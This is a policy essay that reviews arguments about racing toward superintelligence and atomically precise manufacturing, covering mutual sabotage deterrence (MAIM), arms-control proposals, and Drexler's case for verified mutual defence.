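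By the autumn of 2026 Amodei had changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He still believed that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. President Trump was still talking about winning. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) reported many posts from him on the subject that week and agreed with them.

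The argument has returned to Drexler's question of how large a lead must be to give its owner time to be careful. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Extra computing power can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces, so it becomes more valuable as AI improves. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its computing power when American companies could not, or export controls failing.

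A ninefold advantage in factories would matter far less with atomically precise manufacturing. A rival whose machines could copy themselves would make up the difference in just over three doublings. That would take about nine hours if the machines doubled every 10,000 seconds, or nine to ten days if they doubled every three days. The rival would still need designs, energy and materials, but not years to build chip factories. The leader therefore could not slow down and rely on its larger stock of machines, because it would be safe only while its rivals had no working machine.

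In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

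### Why a decisive prize might invite attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case on how a state would probably respond to a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

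The advantage would be decisive only if it arrived suddenly and defeated nuclear deterrence. If it came gradually, other states would keep pace, or would foresee the outcome and intervene. On the racers' own assumptions, then, a rival will be defenceless once the project succeeds, so it has a strong reason to attack before then. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, though strictly it is preventive. The attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the United States would keep the war limited to protect its own cities. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

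Secrecy does not solve the problem. If rivals can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, they will keep up and the programme will gain little. If security is good enough to stop them, they may have no option but to attack, and a project concentrated on a few guarded sites is an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman describe three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and the state would have no need to hurry. Second, the state might mislead its rivals about how close it was, but Katzke and Futerman think its construction, energy use and supply chains would reveal its progress. Third, the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be dangerously close and the leader would have no time to spare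 for safety.

This is a strong argument against the claim that a race is a safe route to security. It does not show that rivals would attack, because a nuclear-armed state leading the race could still retaliate until it succeeded, and a limited war might escalate. How states weigh a certain war now against probable weakness later is a separate question.

Atomically precise manufacturing would be harder to monitor than a giant data centre, because its designers might work in ordinary laboratories and satellites could not detect design work. The leading state could therefore mislead its rivals more easily, and they would find it harder to carry out a limited strike because they would not know what to hit. A frightened government might then feel that it had to choose between doing nothing and the much broader attack on a rival's technical base that Phoenix described.

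### What supporters of a race can answer

One reply is that rivals may not notice the project, or may not believe in it, until it is too late. This is more plausible for atomically precise manufacturing than for AI, because a government would need to be very confident before it started a war over a machine that many scientists think nobody can build. Katzke and Futerman answer that an unaware rival gives nobody a reason to race. But a government might think the technology likely enough to spend a billion dollars on it, yet not nearly likely enough to go to war. States in that position could race for years without attacking one another.

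The danger of an attack would increase as the evidence improved, and a public demonstration of a machine that copied itself might remove most doubts in a day. If the machines doubled quickly, it might then be too late to attack. The leader would therefore want to hide its last steps, and rivals who expected this might act on weaker evidence. Aschenbrenner's deal is badly timed for the same reason. He wanted to offer it when American victory was certain, partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage, but a rival would then be most frightened and least likely to believe an American promise. Drexler's early invitation to the Soviets would have had a better chance.

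The other reply is that restraint may give the lead to someone worse. Katzke and Futerman show the force of this reply with an example. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with catastrophic results. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome the US government considers equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. But if going ahead also carried a separate 15 per cent chance of a disastrous war, the total risk would be about 24 per cent and restraint would be safer. Even with no risk of war, restraint would be safer if it made China cautious enough to cut the chance of its building superintelligence from 20 per cent to 8.

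Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put most weight on this last possibility, that one state's restraint would make its rival less likely to race. They present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They then lower the payoff for a race between two states because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because it may not produce a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do so.

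| What a state does | Racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as does its rival | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Races, as does its rival | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores alone do not defeat the case for racing, because racing scores at least as high as holding back whatever the rival does, and higher if the rival races. Their argument against racing depends on the claim that a state can influence its rival's choice. If racing made the rival certain to race too, racing would score 1, and holding back would score higher on average as long as the rival had more than a one-in-three chance of also holding back. This is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores means much. In 2025 they thought that no true race had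 begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

Under Katzke and Futerman's scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They score holding back alone only one point below a mutual race, but they also say that a state at the mercy of an adversary has suffered the worst possible outcome. If holding back alone scored minus 50, a state would have to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Supporters of a race are in effect arguing that holding back alone should have a very low score. Their opponents can answer that a mutual race should score much lower too, since it could end in nuclear war.

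The case for a trustworthy state getting there first also assumes that the state would stay trustworthy. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would be as dominant at home as abroad, which would make a coup far easier, and that a fast, secret project would leave the public no say in how they used it. Drexler's worry about totalitarian states also applies to democracies, because a democracy with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers or taxpayers. He hoped that this would open up new possibilities for them, but it would also remove much of the bargaining power that has made governments listen to their citizens. Without that support, courts, elections and legislatures would have to restrain a government that had just become stronger than every other state.

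## The view that states can deter a breakthrough by threatening sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treated a rival's temptation to attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed using the same temptation to keep the peace. They argued that if every great power can wreck a rival's project before it succeeds, and they all know it, no government should consider a bid for dominance worthwhile. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies.

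### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a capable state to launch a preventive attack before a rival's project leaves it defenceless. They add a second motive, the fear that the rival might lose control of its superintelligence and endanger everybody.

The attacker has to find the project, judge that it is dangerously close to success, and be able to disable it. The attacker would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and as a last resort to hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down before each escalation. For the threat to work, the rival also has to accept the damage or respond in proportion, since a state that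 expected nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack would probably not launch one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this temptation will exist whatever anyone recommends, but that governments can make it less dangerous. They want states to tell one another which projects they would not tolerate, to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill few people, and to allow inspections. Their main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human researchers.

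The name makes the scheme sound more like nuclear deterrence than it is. Nuclear deterrence depends on forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas this scheme needs each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, objects that it inverts the logic of the Cold War (in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare the scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

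*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why a race to AGI might need some substitute for retaliation. In its version of a nuclear stand-off, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I is a cost the attacker bears either way. Leaving I aside, a state with a 10 per cent chance of disarming its enemy would attack only for a prize worth more than nine times the damage. The better the enemy's second-strike forces, the larger the prize would have to be. In the model's race to AGI, nobody can retaliate, and a state that waits does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. The threshold for going ahead then does not depend on D at all, however terrible the disaster might be. A threat of sabotage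 would restore a penalty for going ahead, though at the lower steps the penalty is only the loss of a project.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could watch the other well enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he points out that progress depends not only on chips, computing power and data centres but also on new algorithms, which outsiders can easily miss. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which it had built for much less than American companies were spending.

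Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and end up dominated. Arnold also describes how fear could escalate, since a state that thinks its rival is about to sabotage it has a reason to sabotage the rival first. Spying might make matters worse, because an agent who can see how far a project has got can often steal its methods too.

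Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is poor. This is a good answer to the fear that a rival could hide a whole project. It is a weaker answer to Arnold's main point, because a government can measure a building's heat by satellite but would need spies or inspectors to learn whether the machines inside are being used to serve customers or to design better AI.

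Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). The threshold of fully automated research already looks blurred. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the early stages of AI speeding up its own development as arguably visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

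David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a red line at automated research is about as late as one could be. An earlier line is difficult to set because developers themselves cannot predict exactly what their next model will do. He also argues that the case for deterrence is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it needs inspectors to detect. To obtain inspection, it would have to threaten something else the rival values, which is closer to blackmail.

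Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. States could begin with a vague limit and clarify it through talks, or through minor sabotage if talks failed. Abecassis thinks a recursion might be over in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

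Vague limits probably deter deliberate, obvious provocations, but they are less useful against a rival that crosses the limit without realising it or thinks everyone else is about to cross it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race to superintelligence and correctly say that it would exist without their scheme. But a standing policy of attacking on suspicion could still increase it.

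### Whether sabotage would achieve enough

Deterrence by denial means persuading an opponent that an action will fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the opponent regret it even if it succeeds. Strategists usually consider denial steadier. Sabotage of an AI project is a form of denial, but Abecassis doubts that it would prevent much. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they could return to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small.

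The threat of sabotage that might fail may not deter a government. If the government values superintelligence at a hundred times what the project costs, and losing the project is the only penalty, it will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 99 per cent chance of stopping the project. The RAND critics similarly argue that a state that gives up its project under threat loses the same thing as a state that is attacked, so it may as well try.

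However, delay matters more in a race than this calculation suggests. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so an attack that delayed the Americans by six months would have erased their lead. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the scheme would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal of every demand would reveal its intentions.

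It is harder to say whether any state would dare to carry out the threat. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think a threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur, and they cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme does not depend on retaliation or even on knowing who carried out an attack. This answers the comparison to nuclear deterrence, but not the objection that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. If a vague American threat is enough to protect the power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it might protect American data centres too.

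The balance could also change as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing, but warn that better surveillance could rule out covert sabotage and better security could defeat cyberattacks. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Supporters of the scheme therefore have a reason to oppose the best security for AI projects, as Delaney points out in a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. This is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who also want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists.

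### How likely it is, and what critics would do instead

Delaney reduced the argument to three claims about an American lead, each assuming that the ones before it are true. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims are true. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a scheme can seem plausible at every step and still probably fail.

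Hendrycks and colleagues revised their paper in April 2025, and the reply with Khoja that September is their fullest answer to the critics. Since then, some of the RAND critics have developed alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all make their societies harder to damage. He would disperse and protect data centres rather than keep them vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, as well as ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

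Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment offering total dominance. He concedes that a single profound threshold might make leaders more tempted to attack. Theorists of war have found that a visible threat of attack can deter an arms programme, so threatening sabotage might help in that case, provided the threshold were also visible.

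### A nanofactory as the target

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor these critics apply the scheme to atomically precise manufacturing, so the comparison here is an inference from their arguments and the arithmetic of doubling.

In one respect, a limit would be easier to set than in AI, because a machine's ability to make a complete working copy of itself is a much clearer threshold than any level of automated research. But the machine would cross that threshold inside a laboratory, where rivals might not notice. Phoenix and Treder's starter nanofactory would not show up on a satellite image. Abecassis would solve the equivalent problem in AI by setting the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. The path to a nanofactory may have no such bottleneck, since the research would probably use microscopes, chemical synthesis and design software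 that universities and drug companies already have.

Rivals would eventually notice the project as it grew. Suppose a state starts with one kilogram of machinery and its rivals notice when it has a thousand tonnes, after about twenty doublings. Ten more doublings would take it to a million tonnes. If the machines double every three days, the rivals have a month to act before that point. If the machines double every 10,000 seconds, the rivals have 28 hours, which is too short for a warning, a round of covert sabotage and a negotiation. They would have to go almost straight to the most violent step or do nothing.

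An attack would also achieve less. A strike that destroys a fraction f of the machines sets their owner back by log₂(1/(1 − f)) doublings, as long as the remaining machines still have designs, energy and materials.

| Share destroyed | Setback if machines double every 10,000 seconds | Every 3 days | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 28 minutes | 12 hours | 2 months |
| 90 per cent | 9 hours | 10 days | 3.3 years |
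| 99.9 per cent | 28 hours | 30 days | 10 years |

One surviving kilogram of machines could replace a million tonnes in about three and a half days at the fastest of these speeds, or in three months if the machines doubled every three days. An owner who expected an attack could hide a few machines in different places at almost no cost. By contrast, a country that lost its data centres would have to wait for chip factories to replace the hardware, and Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could block those supplies for months or years.

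Sabotage would therefore have to come before the first machine worked, when the targets would be researchers, instruments and files. That suggests the kind of attack Phoenix describes, on a country's whole technical base, and the victim would be less likely to show restraint than after a limited strike on a remote data centre.

The threat could also encourage developers to work in secret. Hiding a giant AI project is expensive, so its developer has some reason to stay visible and negotiate. Hiding a small laboratory costs much less, though secrecy may slow its research. A threat against any project close to success would fall mostly on open projects, because everyone could see how close they were. Governments could avoid this by promising not to sabotage open projects, but they would need some way to check that a project really was open.

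Theft might work better than destruction. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently written by them, suggests that stealing a rival's AI model is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Stealing a working nanofactory and its design files would also narrow the gap, and the thief's country could start doubling its stock of nanofactories at once. The theft would have to happen early. If the stock doubles every three days, a country that starts a month late would have about one nanofactory for every thousand of the leader's until the leader ran short of materials or energy. Every theft would also put the technology in more hands, and if spies could steal a nanofactory, terrorists could too.

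The scheme would carry over best if early systems were slow and bulky. Rivals might be able to monitor and disable plants with the vats of fluid that Gubrud had in mind. If the number of machines doubled every year, destroying nine-tenths of them would set their owner back more than three years. But a state growing that slowly would not gain a decisive advantage overnight, so its rivals would have less reason to attack.

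## The view that rivals can reach a stable agreement

A government that cannot find a rival's nanofactory in time to destroy it might still persuade the rival to allow inspections. Writers who favour an agreement disagree about what states should give up. Gubrud would limit how much they build, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology would have a single programme supply the whole world, and Altmann would ban particular kinds of weapon. Drexler, who in 1986 wanted the democracies to win the race, now thinks rivals should eventually build up their defences together until neither side could gain by attacking.

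### Promising not to build up

Gubrud most feared the sheer mass of weapons that assemblers could produce. He thought other states could check a state's promise not to produce weapons on that scale or prepare factories to do so, though he knew people could easily dismiss a ban on making weapons with assemblers as impossible to verify. Under what he called voluntary transparency, each state would let its treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on its territory.

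Such an agreement would suit a technology whose products can change overnight, because monitors would not need to know what a factory was making as long as there were too few factories to matter. Monitoring would become harder as civilian use grew. A country whose nanofactories made all its houses and cars would be ready for a huge arms build-up without having broken its promise, so monitors would have to watch what came out of the factories.

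Gubrud wanted states to reach some agreements long before the technology existed. Apart from nuclear disarmament, he thought the most important was a worldwide treaty against testing or placing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. He also wanted states to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space while these are still too hard to reach to be worth fighting over.

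He expected a weak system of controls to fail in a serious crisis, because even an ordinary threat of force could make a state withdraw. States would therefore have to set up controls while they were on good terms. That is when they are least likely to do so, since arms control has no natural supporters except a public that is afraid of war. In the long run he wanted an integrated security system, in which nations would agree on common laws while keeping their local laws and customs. He did not explain who would command its forces or what it would do about a powerful member that broke the rules.

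### One programme for the whole world

The Center's plan addresses a problem that Gubrud's leaves open, which is that almost every country will want the technology for peaceful reasons. Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy intelligence officer writing for a military journal, describes the plan and builds on it in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*. A closely guarded crash programme would develop a nanofactory before anyone else. It would then give nanofactories to countries and organisations around the world, perhaps even to individuals, starting with the poorest regions. These would be the only legal nanofactories, and built-in limits would stop them from making forbidden products.

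Free nanofactories would remove most of a country's peaceful reasons to develop its own, and the programme could withhold the free ones from governments that tried to. Vandermolen also hoped that ending poverty would make civil wars and conflicts over resources less likely. But a government that wanted military power would still have a reason to cheat, and a secret laboratory would be hard to find.

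The nanofactories would also be a target. Vandermolen expected every hacker in the world to try to break their locks, so he wanted each machine to destroy itself if tampered with. The programme could easily replace it. However, the locks would have to be extraordinarily good. If a million nanofactories were in use, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of being unlocked, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one being unlocked within the year. If that machine and its copies could each make another every three days, its owner would have about a thousand in a month. Vandermolen considered making the machines depend on a special feedstock additive, which the programme could ration, but thought the feedstock might then become as valuable as oil and defeat the purpose of the plan.

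He proposed an international control organisation in which the United States would have a major role but would not run the system alone. He thought an American programme might fall behind one that drew on scientists from many countries, and that the country's reputation would suffer badly if it became the only power with the technology. He rejected a research ban because nobody could verify it and the countries that obeyed would have no defence against one that cheated. He thought leaving matters to the market was "essentially a strategy of hope". The technology might be ten years away or fifty, but the diplomacy would take many years, so he wanted to start at once.

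Vandermolen admitted that such an organisation would be "supremely difficult" to establish and that keeping its work secure would be even harder. Scientists from rival countries would learn how to build a nanofactory and could take that knowledge home. If the organisation excluded them, their governments would see it as another competitor. Even if the organisation succeeded, it would briefly have the overwhelming lead that Drexler had wanted for the democracies, and every government would want to know who controlled it.

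### Banning kinds of weapon

Preventive arms control means limiting a weapon before anyone deploys it. Altmann judged military uses of nanotechnology by whether they would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, destabilize the military balance, encourage arms races and the spread of weapons, or endanger people and their rights. He recommended limits in seven areas.

| Area | Recommended limit | Main concern |
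|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban those smaller than several centimetres | Less stable military balance |
| New conventional weapons | No metal-free small arms or ammunition; keep the treaty on conventional forces in Europe up to date | Damage to existing treaties |
| Changes to soldiers' bodies | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses | Human rights |
| Armed autonomous systems | Ban them or, failing that, have a person decide when to fire | Laws of war and stability |
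| Very small mobile machines | Ban nearly all those below 20 to 50 centimetres | Use by terrorists |
| Space weapons | General ban | Attacks on satellites |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Strengthen the existing conventions | Treaties and terrorism |

Such bans are easier to verify than numerical limits when production is very fast. Inspectors have to keep counting missiles if a treaty allows a thousand of them, but finding a single armed robot the size of an insect is enough to prove a violation if the treaty bans them. Altmann's limits also cover several of the weapons that worried Gubrud most. The size limit would outlaw the tiny machines that might disable a nuclear arsenal and many of the small ones that might fill the oceans, and the ban on space weapons would keep rival fleets out of orbit.

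But none of the seven limits applies to factories. A state with nanofactories and the designs on file could obey all seven and still be a few days away from a forbidden arsenal. Altmann recognised that the bans would not be enough in the long term. He thought preventing misuse would then require "very intense inspection rights" and stronger international criminal law.

He thought much depended on the United States, which in 2005 was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He argued that limits were in its interest, because the most dangerous weapons could threaten Americans too if opponents or terrorists acquired them. The argument is reasonable for a leading country that expects others to catch up within a few years, but less persuasive for one that expects to win outright.

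### Drexler's case for sharing

Drexler makes his later case for cooperation in a 2018 talk and in *AI Prospects*, a series of online articles he began in 2024. The articles are mainly about AI, which he expects to let people design, produce and deploy complicated systems far faster. He mentions atomically precise manufacturing only as a longer-term prospect, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on the series. His argument depends on a huge increase in what states can produce, so it applies to either technology.

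He starts from the claim, in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), that no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what new weapons its rivals will have, or how a war would go if both sides had AI that adapted as they fought. A state that did become confident of winning might provoke a preventive attack. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he is more confident about the distant future than about next year. Nobody knows who will be ahead at any point, but he thinks everyone can expect productive capacity to become enormous.

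That expectation could change what a state has to gain from conquest. Drexler presented this idea in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and developed it in a 2024 article with the same title. "Paretotopian" is his word for a future that almost everybody would strongly prefer to the present. He assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same however much a state already has.

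Suppose two states each own half of the world's resources, which total 1, and new technology increases the total to 1,000. A state that keeps its half goes from 0.5 to 500, a gain of ln(1000), or 6.9, in logarithmic utility. A state that takes everything goes from 0.5 to 1,000, a gain of ln(2000), or 7.6. If failure would leave a state with its original 0.5, trying to take everything is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 6.9/7.6, or about 91 per cent. This threshold is much lower for small increases in resources.

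| Growth in total resources | Value of keeping half | Value of taking everything | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | Any chance at all |
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 1.1 | 37 per cent |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 3.0 | 77 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 7.6 | 91 per cent |

An unequal division also becomes easier to accept the more total resources grow. If two states start with 0.5 units each and the total grows by half, a state that gets 10 per cent of the new total falls to 0.15 units. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same share is 100 units, two hundred times what the state started with.

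Drexler thinks the logarithm may exaggerate the temptation to take everything. It assigns the same value to doubling an income of $100,000 as to doubling one of $100 million, yet most people who earn $100,000 a year would care far more about the first doubling. War could also leave the loser much worse off. If a failed attempt would cost a state nine-tenths of its original resources, the state would need a 93 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt.

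Drexler points out that the result depends on leaders considering the whole increase in a single decision. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year and a government looked only one year ahead, trying to take everything would be worthwhile with a 7 per cent chance of success. A thousandfold increase therefore does little for peace if leaders do not expect it.

The calculation also assumes that a state is certain to receive its half if it holds back. If the state thinks its rival has only a 70 per cent chance of sharing, and expects to gain nothing otherwise, a 64 per cent chance of successful conquest is enough to tempt it. Even lower odds would tempt it if it feared that the rival would conquer it. Abundance makes an agreement more valuable, but the state still needs a reason to believe that its rival will honour the agreement.

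### Whether states want wealth or power

States may care less about how much they have than about having more than their rivals. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the heavy investment in AI by the United States, China and others to its potential to make a state much more powerful. If a government wants power over others, multiplying what every state has by a thousand gives it nothing, because its share stays the same.

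A mixed motive is probably more realistic. Suppose a state considers trying to take 90 per cent of the new total. If it cares only about its own resources, it needs a 92 per cent chance of success. If it cares equally about the logarithm of its advantage over its rival, it needs only a 71 per cent chance, and if it gives that second aim three times the weight of the first, it needs 49 per cent. A strong desire for superiority can therefore undo much of the effect of abundance in discouraging an attack.

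Drexler thinks people could keep their relative status while everyone became rich. In the 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poor had only orbital spacecraft. He concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

The answer about security matters more, because governments often want superior power mainly to protect themselves. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that a rival with vast resources is not a threat unless it uses them against you. If each side could defend itself against a richer neighbour, relative wealth would matter much less. He says that abundance alone will not provide this security, so his case depends on whether defence can be strong enough and whether each side can see that the other is not preparing to attack.

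### Showing some facts and hiding others

Structured transparency means revealing agreed facts while keeping other information secret. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler points out that Washington and Moscow did this with their nuclear forces. They allowed each other to fly surveillance aircraft over military facilities, but restricted the cameras and the number of flights. They let inspectors visit missile sites and factories under agreed rules, and opened missile silos so that satellites could see inside.

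Drexler wants a much wider range of tools. A monitoring system could remove identifying details, answer only certain kinds of question, or limit how many questions anyone could ask. It could also delay releasing information until the information no longer had tactical value. An AI system inside a sealed facility could examine everything and report only signs of a violation. Opening the records further might require keys held by several governments. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches for AI tools, includes the similar idea that secure AI systems could let people share sensitive information with trusted intermediaries.

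Applying this to nanofactories could make Gubrud's promise much easier to keep. A sealed monitor might report the total mass of new machinery each day and whether any product was on a forbidden list, without revealing commercial designs. Rivals could then detect a build-up without stealing one another's technology. Commercial secrecy, which drove the allies apart in *Unbounding the Future*, would do less damage.

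Some secrecy should remain, since uncertainty can be stabilising. A monitoring system that revealed the positions of missile submarines, for example, would make a first strike easier. Drexler admits that large monitoring systems would be complex and would need to be reliable and trusted by governments that distrust one another. He thinks trust could grow in steps if each side could examine how the system was designed, built and run. Monitors could report only on factories that their owners had disclosed, so inspectors would still need another way to find hidden ones.

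### Defences on a massive scale

Drexler's proposal no longer depends on a single leader building the shields he described in 1986. He now wants rivals to deploy defensive systems together, with limits that each can verify. He argues that with enough production, defenders could greatly outnumber attackers. If one interceptor has an even chance of stopping a missile, ten independent attempts at each missile would let through about one in a thousand. He therefore finds it misleading to ask whether a technology favours attack or defence, because the question usually assumes that both sides deploy similar amounts.

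This works only if attackers cannot build missiles just as quickly, so Drexler combines the defences with verification that nobody is building new offensive weapons. The combination is plausible for missiles, which travel a long way and are fairly easy to recognise, but less convincing for Gubrud's mixed fleets, where a shot might arrive before any warning. Drexler asserts that AI, "properly positioned", can thwart anything, but he does not describe a complete defence or test one against an enemy with similar AI. If "properly positioned" can mean whatever is needed, the same claim could be made about AI used for attack.

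His payoff figures in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) show why verification would matter even if the defences worked. If both states cooperate, each scores 95. If only one seeks domination and wins, it scores 100 and the other scores minus 100. If both seek domination, either could win, and at even odds each scores zero on average. Both states would therefore prefer cooperation to a race, but each could still gain 5 points by cheating on a rival that cooperates.

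If detecting a violation in time only restarted the race, a 5 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to remove the gain from cheating. But a state that kept its word would want a much higher chance, because it could lose 195 points from each violation it missed. An inspection system might therefore make cheating unprofitable and still be too weak to make an honest government feel safe.

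### A late turn

Drexler wants analysts to prepare plans that leaders can adopt later, when the dangers of the race become obvious, because he does not expect governments to stop competing now. In the scenario he sketched in 2024, studies and unofficial talks first show that defensive systems could work. Growing uncertainty then forces governments to reconsider, and they already have detailed proposals to discuss. They deploy defences and monitoring in coordinated steps, and the great powers end up independent and much safer. He thinks this might take years, or perhaps only months.

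If one state sees the advantages of mutual security before the other, Drexler suggests that it put pressure on its rival, using warnings more than threats. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he distinguishes a threat, which is a promise to punish, from a warning about what will naturally follow. A government could warn that continuing the race might destroy both countries, and nobody would have to wonder whether it was bluffing. He adds that if a rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused it, the refusal could indicate hostile intent. But a government might also refuse because it doubted that the defences would work, and treating its doubt as hostility could restart the race.

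Drexler wants governments to keep their arms industries but redirect them to making defences and monitoring equipment, so that contractors and military laboratories would have new work and no reason to oppose the agreement. This is more realistic than expecting them to accept closure, but the factories and skills needed for a new arms race would still be there if the agreement failed.

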